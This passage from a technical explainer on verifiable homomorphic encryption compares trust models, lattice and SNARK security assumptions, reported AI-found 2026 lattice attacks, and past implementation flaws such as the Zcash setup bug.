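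| FHE with an enclave for correctness | The key holder; for correctness, also the hardware and the monitor | The key holder | Anyone who accepts the security chip's signature | About 3% on top of FHE | False results, but the data stay encrypted at first |
| FHE with repeated computation | The key holder and most of the servers, or one checker who objects in time | The key holder | Anyone with all the inputs | One more FHE run per checker, or 1% more with 1% spot checks | A colluding majority can approve a false result, which others can expose later |
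| MPC with cheating detection | At least one of the servers | Nobody, unless all the servers collude | The servers that take part | Heavy network traffic and many rounds of messages | Full collusion exposes everything and leaves no trace |
| Obfuscation | New cryptography and whoever created the program | Nobody, apart from the permitted results | Nobody needs to, since wrong results stay encrypted | Infeasible | Broken cryptography could release the key |

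If the party doing the computing is allowed to see the data, an ordinary zero-knowledge proof is the better choice. If it isn't, an enclave is better, provided everyone trusts the chip makers and the people with physical access to the machine. Multiparty computation (MPC) suits parties that can run their own servers over fast connections. If the data must stay encrypted on someone else's machine, the better choice is FHE with independent servers repeating the computation. If those servers can't have all the inputs, an enclave trusted only for integrity can replace them. Verifiable FHE with a cryptographic proof is better only when the parties can't agree on any hardware or group of servers to trust, and the computation is small enough to prove.

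## How secure are the assumptions underneath?

Although verifiable FHE can work without trusted hardware or servers, its security depends on mathematical problems that seem hard but have not been proved to be. Secrecy and integrity can depend on different problems. A fast way to solve ring-LWE would let the server read the data, but a proof built on other assumptions would still show what it had computed. If someone broke the SNARK, the server could return false results, but the data would stay encrypted unless the server then mounted a reaction attack.

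### What has to be hard

Secrecy requires ring-LWE to be hard. A scheme that bootstraps with a single key also has to stay secure when it encrypts that key, a property called *circular security*. Ordinary security (IND-CPA) does not guarantee this. For example, any secure public-key cipher can be modified to output the message unencrypted whenever the message is the secret key. An attacker who doesn't know the key cannot submit it as a message, so the modified cipher still meets IND-CPA. But a key holder who publishes an encryption of the key reveals it. Cryptographers know of no such weakness in BFV, BGV, CKKS or TFHE, but they have not proved that the hardness of ring-LWE implies circular security.

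Integrity depends on the proof system, and some SNARKs use lattices too. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* describes Lattice Jolt, which proves the execution of ordinary programs and whose commitments rely on the hardness of a problem called Module-SIS. In the plain version, SIS (short integer solution), the task is to find small whole numbers, not all zero, that make a given sum equal zero. Modulo 17, for example, 3x + 5y is zero for x = 4 and y = 1. Suppose the commitment to two small numbers is 3w₁ + 5w₂ modulo 17. Adding the solution (4, 1) to the committed numbers leaves the commitment unchanged, so (1, 2) and (5, 3) both give 13. With thousands of numbers and a large modulus, nobody knows how to find such a solution in feasible time. Module-SIS replaces the numbers with polynomials.

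| Proof system | What soundness rests on | Could a large quantum computer forge proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| Groth16, Pinocchio | Elliptic curves with pairings, and a setup secret that nobody kept | Yes |
| plonky2 | A hash function | Nobody knows an efficient way |
| Lattice Jolt | Module-SIS | Not at practical sizes with known algorithms |
| Atapoor and colleagues' BGV proof | A lattice assumption that fails against quantum attackers | Possibly, although nobody has shown how |

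If the SNARK and the encryption both rest on structured lattices, one discovery could weaken both.

### Lattices with a pattern

A lattice is a regular grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of given vectors. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard in hundreds of dimensions. Recovering an LWE key amounts to this task, because the exact products a·s lie on a grid and the noise moves each ciphertext slightly off it.

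In ring-LWE, the grid has a pattern. With n = 2, multiplying the secret s₀ + s₁X by 3 + 5X gives the coefficients 3s₀ − 5s₁ and 5s₀ + 3s₁. Both equations use the numbers 3 and 5, whereas plain LWE would use four unrelated numbers. For n = 8,192, ring-LWE needs 8,192 numbers and plain LWE needs 67 million. This saving makes FHE practical, but attackers could try to exploit the pattern that makes it possible.

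Module-LWE lies between the two. Its secret is a list of k polynomials, where k is called the *rank*. Ring-LWE has rank 1. ML-KEM, the US standard for quantum-resistant key agreement, uses polynomials with 256 coefficients and ranks of 2, 3 or 4. ML-DSA, the matching standard for digital signatures, also uses polynomials with 256 coefficients.

### Anthropic's papers of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the results. Anthropic had briefed several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, two weeks before publication.

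The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of ring-LWE and Module-LWE. It applies to power-of-two cyclotomic rings, which are the polynomials with Xⁿ = −1 that FHE normally uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as

n^(poly(k)·log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank, the running time is *quasi-polynomial*, so it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. Suppose an older attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps at n = 32,768. With the same modulus and n = 65,536, it would take roughly 2²⁵⁶, or 2¹²⁸ times as many. The expression n^(log n) rises only from 2²²⁵ to 2²⁵⁶, a factor of 2³¹. Longer polynomials therefore buy much less protection against a quantum attacker than cryptographers had believed.

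The attack does not currently threaten the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. CIRG calls the computation it requires "galactic" and states that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to attack their smallest versions. Both standards reach higher security levels by raising the rank, which appears in the exponent, while keeping n fixed.

Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other results in the papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG considers all this meaningful evidence for the schemes built on unstructured lattices.

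Before the papers were out, the quantum computing theorist Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that structured lattice problems no longer counted as "quantumly hard", and expected cryptographers to fall back on plain LWE. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later, more cautious update. The running time is also exponential in a power of the rank, so the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part.

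In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), Ryan, of the security firm Trail of Bits, advises users of the standards to do nothing for now. Ryan notes that the attack needs extremely large degrees, while the standards use 256, 512 or 1,024. Justin Thaler, who leads the development of Jolt and belongs to CIRG, found that the security estimates for Lattice Jolt, ML-KEM and ML-DSA stay the same, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic quantum attack leaves Jolt security estimate unchanged* (2026). The result still matters for proofs because the algorithm targets Module-SIS as well as Module-LWE, according to EconoTimes' *a16z Urges Broader Post-Quantum Defenses After Anthropic Presents Algorithm* (2026).

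These readings are consistent about the attack as it stands today but leave open how far it will improve. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break any practical system. Aaronson notes that researchers very often improve the constants in such algorithms. Anthropic reported less long-term confidence in both standards, though it also said the method does not extend to a practical threat.

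### What this means for FHE

CIRG's estimate of the resources the attack needs covers key exchange and signatures, so the consequence for FHE is an inference. The new attack improves relative to older ones as the polynomials get longer, but the resources it needs rise steeply with the rank. ML-KEM is a poor target because its polynomials are short and its rank is above 1. BGV, BFV and CKKS use long polynomials at rank 1. Smart's *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* gives typical BGV sizes of 2¹⁵ or 2¹⁶ coefficients, and the CKKS configuration described earlier also has 2¹⁶. (The lattice an attacker builds from a ring-LWE ciphertext has a slightly higher rank than the secret.) These schemes are therefore probably more exposed than the key-exchange and signature standards to any improvement of the attack. TFHE is less exposed than these schemes because it uses at most 2,048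 coefficients.

CIRG's formula is not precise enough to determine whether the attack on CKKS takes more or fewer than 2¹²⁸ operations, the level FHE designers usually aim for. Putting n = 2¹⁶ into n^(log n) gives 2²⁵⁶, but the same calculation is far too low for ML-KEM. With n = 256 it gives 2⁶⁴, whereas CIRG puts the figure for ML-KEM-512 far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the true exponent is more than 15 times as large. If the whole excess came from constants that apply at every rank, breaking CKKS would take more than 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ operations. If it all came from the rank, it might vanish at rank 1 and leave 2²⁵⁶. The constant in the exponent could even be below 1 at rank 1, and a constant of 1/4 would give 2⁶⁴. The formula also leaves out factors that depend on the length of the input, which is very large in FHE.

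Large moduli are a further reason for caution. If the dimension n and the noise stay the same, a larger modulus makes LWE easier to solve, and levelled FHE needs a huge modulus compared with its noise. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE. It required a modulus above roughly n^2.6. Smart found that BGV, whose modulus is typically about n^68, met the algorithm's conditions, but ML-KEM, ML-DSA and TFHE did not. Eight days after publication, two researchers independently found a bug that Chen could not fix (Schneier, 2024, *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*). Had the algorithm been correct, it would have applied to BGV but not to ML-KEM or ML-DSA, so evidence that ML-KEM is secure does not necessarily apply to FHE.

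### Faster attacks on ordinary computers

CIRG distinguishes Anthropic's algorithm from recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. They build on OpenAI's refutation, in October 2026, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-standing conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, presents one such attack, which ChatGPT derived under Smart's prompting. It rewrites ring-LWE with a secret of zeros and ones as a network of N connected bits, where N is proportional to the number of coefficients. The running time is then

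2^O(N/√(log N))

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than N, so the attack eventually overtakes the older ones, but only when N is extremely large. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input larger than that.

Plain LWE has a subexponential attack as well. In *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, Hu (2026) proves that the attack's time and memory are bounded by 2 to the power n/ln ln n, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The divisor ln ln n is 1.9 for n = 1,024 and 2.4 for n = 65,536, so the bound matters for theory but hardly affects the choice of parameters. The result does not directly cover structured lattices.

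### What less structure would cost

CIRG recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different foundations, and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) also advises choosing parameters that can withstand AI-driven improvements in attacks. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells FHE products.

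This advice applies only partly to FHE. A hybrid key exchange combines two ciphers so that an attacker has to break both. An FHE server has to compute on the ciphertexts it receives, so any second layer would have to be homomorphic too. The data owner can add ordinary encryption to its ciphertexts in transit, but this protects them only from eavesdroppers, not from the server.

Raising the security level usually means using longer polynomials, against which the new algorithm makes the most progress. A higher rank would resist it better. Aaronson recalls asking people, when the standards were chosen, why they would "dance on the ledge" instead of accepting larger keys. For key exchange, the increase in size is moderate. The smallest public key is 9.6 kB for FrodoKEM, which uses plain LWE, and 800 bytes for ML-KEM. For FHE, the increase is much larger. The three designs below have the same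 total dimension, 32,768, and an 868-bit modulus. According to Ryan, the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure, so all three would be about equally hard to break with them. The sizes follow from the definitions and assume a direct translation of BFV-style multiplication.

| | Ring: k = 1, n = 32,768 | Module: k = 16, n = 2,048 | No structure: k = 32,768, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
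| Numbers stored per encrypted value | 2 | 17 | 32,769 |
| Products of secret-key parts that the relinearisation key must encrypt | 1 | 136 | 537 million |
| Size of the relinearisation key, before splitting into digits | 7 MB | 514 MB | 1.9 petabytes |

Other designs avoid the enormous key. Gentry, Sahai and Waters published one in 2013 that uses matrices as ciphertexts and multiplies them without relinearisation, but each matrix encrypts a single small value. The module design in the middle column looks more realistic if the attack improves, although its ciphertexts are 8.5 times as long per value and each multiplication involves far more terms.

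### Forging a proof

Pairing-based SNARKs such as Groth16 would fall to Shor's algorithm, which solves the elliptic-curve problems they rely on. a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* estimates that breaking a common 256-bit curve would take hundreds of thousands to millions of physical qubits, and finds no existing machine close to that. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* reports Cloudflare's estimate that Anthropic's lattice algorithm would need at least billions of *logical* qubits, each of which takes many physical ones. Quantum computers would therefore threaten Groth16 long before ring-LWE.

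Elliptic curves may have a more immediate problem. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found separate, undisclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The companies say these weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* reports that one cryptographer saw a list of algorithms the US National Security Agency wants checked and inferred that 256-bit curves are probably broken or weaker than thought. The security firm Bitsight read the same list as only an inventory. Groth16 relies on pairings, which require special curves that neither reading covers, so any effect on it is speculation. A regulator choosing a proof system now could avoid the question by using one based on hashes.

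There are doubts about hash-based proofs too. The prover derives its test point by hashing its commitments, a step known as the *Fiat–Shamir transform*, and security proofs usually treat the hash as a random function. But a real hash function is a program, which can run inside the computation being proved. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov used this in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) to attack a standard proof system built on GKR. For any hash function, they construct a circuit that computes its own test point and sets its values so that a false claim passes there. They can also replace any program with one that gives the same result on every input but for which they can prove any output they choose, so testing the program would not reveal the change.

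The CKKS proofs by Cascudo and colleagues use a variant of GKR, but the attack doesn't automatically carry over to them. The attacker needs to choose the circuit. In the auditor's protocol described earlier, the developer publishes the circuit, so the auditor should check that it contains only neural network layers and no hidden hash function.

The security of FRI, the low-degree test inside plonky2 and HELIOPOLIS, depends partly on how many entries the verifier reads. In plonky2's standard settings, the prover extends its lists eightfold and the verifier reads 28 places. Designers had conjectured that a false list survives each reading with a probability of about 1/8, which gives 84 bits of security for 28 readings. They could prove only a bound of about 1/√8, which gives 42. A small puzzle that the prover must solve for each attempt adds 16 bits, for totals of 100 and 58. The conjecture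 concerns *proximity gaps*, which describe how random combinations of lists behave when some of the lists are far from valid. In November 2025, Crites and Stewart, among others, disproved its strongest form, so designers can no longer rely on that form, although the counterexamples do not yield forged proofs. Relying only on the proved bound requires about twice as many readings, which makes the proofs longer.

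### Mistakes above the assumption

Attackers can often break a scheme without making progress on the hard problem underneath it. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes a search in which AI agents looked for flaws in published designs and exact tests filtered out their many wrong guesses. Eight designs failed at parameters or claims their inventors had stated, and every failure lay "one level above the assumption". One was a lattice-based commitment that can be opened to any message. A developer who used it to commit to model weights could pass an audit and then swap the model without changing the commitment.

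Proof circuits commonly fail because a constraint is missing, such as the limit on the quotient in the earlier division of 219 by 4. Any SNARK would still produce valid proofs for the faulty circuit, because the error is in the statement being proved.

Errors in the proof system can also go unnoticed for years. In 2018, Ariel Gabizon found that the public setup of the cryptocurrency Zcash, which used a variant of Pinocchio, included values that should have been left out. Anyone who noticed them could have forged proofs and created coins at any time since the launch in 2016. Zcash hides the amounts in its private transactions, so its developers could look only for indirect signs of counterfeiting, and they found none. Forgeries would also be hard to detect in verifiable FHE, because a false encrypted result looks like any other. In 2025, developers of the Solana blockchain fixed another flaw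 that would have allowed forgeries. The Fiat–Shamir hash in its proofs about encrypted balances left out some of the values it had to cover.

FHE libraries add their own risks. OpenFHE's default settings let Cheon and colleagues recover keys, and a library can also leak information through the hardware it runs on. In 2022, the RevEAL attack recovered messages from older versions of Microsoft's SEAL library by measuring a device's power consumption during a single encryption. Neither the hardness of ring-LWE nor a proof from the server protects against this, because the leak happens on the client's side.

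### Secrets have to last longer than proofs

Anyone who stores FHE ciphertexts today can decrypt them decades from now if someone breaks ring-LWE by then. Moving to a new scheme doesn't protect the copies already stored. A proof, however, has to resist forgery only until the verifier has relied on it. Thaler drew a similar distinction a year before the lattice results. The Quantum Insider's *a16z Researcher Calls for Measured Quantum Security Shift, Not Panic* (2025) summarises the advice to deploy post-quantum encryption for sensitive data at once but move to post-quantum digital signatures more slowly.

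The bank's score on one card payment may stop being sensitive within a few years. The hospital's CT scan should stay private for the patient's lifetime, so the hospital benefits more from a larger safety margin in the encryption than from one in the proof.

A proof can remain zero-knowledge even after the assumption behind its soundness is broken. According to Thaler, the privacy-preserving version of Lattice Jolt will keep the private data used to make a saved proof hidden even if someone solves its lattice problem decades later. In verifiable FHE, a proof of this kind would hide the server's weights from anyone who studied it. It would not protect the data owner's inputs, which are in the ciphertexts.

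Public verification makes this exposure worse if every verifier receives a copy of the ciphertexts. The data owner could instead give verifiers a hash of the ciphertexts, and the server could prove that it used ciphertexts matching that hash. Because each ciphertext is 15.7 MB, the hashing would add considerably to the proof.

Old proofs also lose their value as evidence once the assumption behind them is known to be broken, because anyone could then forge a proof and backdate it. A regulator that wants to keep an audit on file should therefore have the proof timestamped when it arrives, by a method that does not depend on the same assumption.
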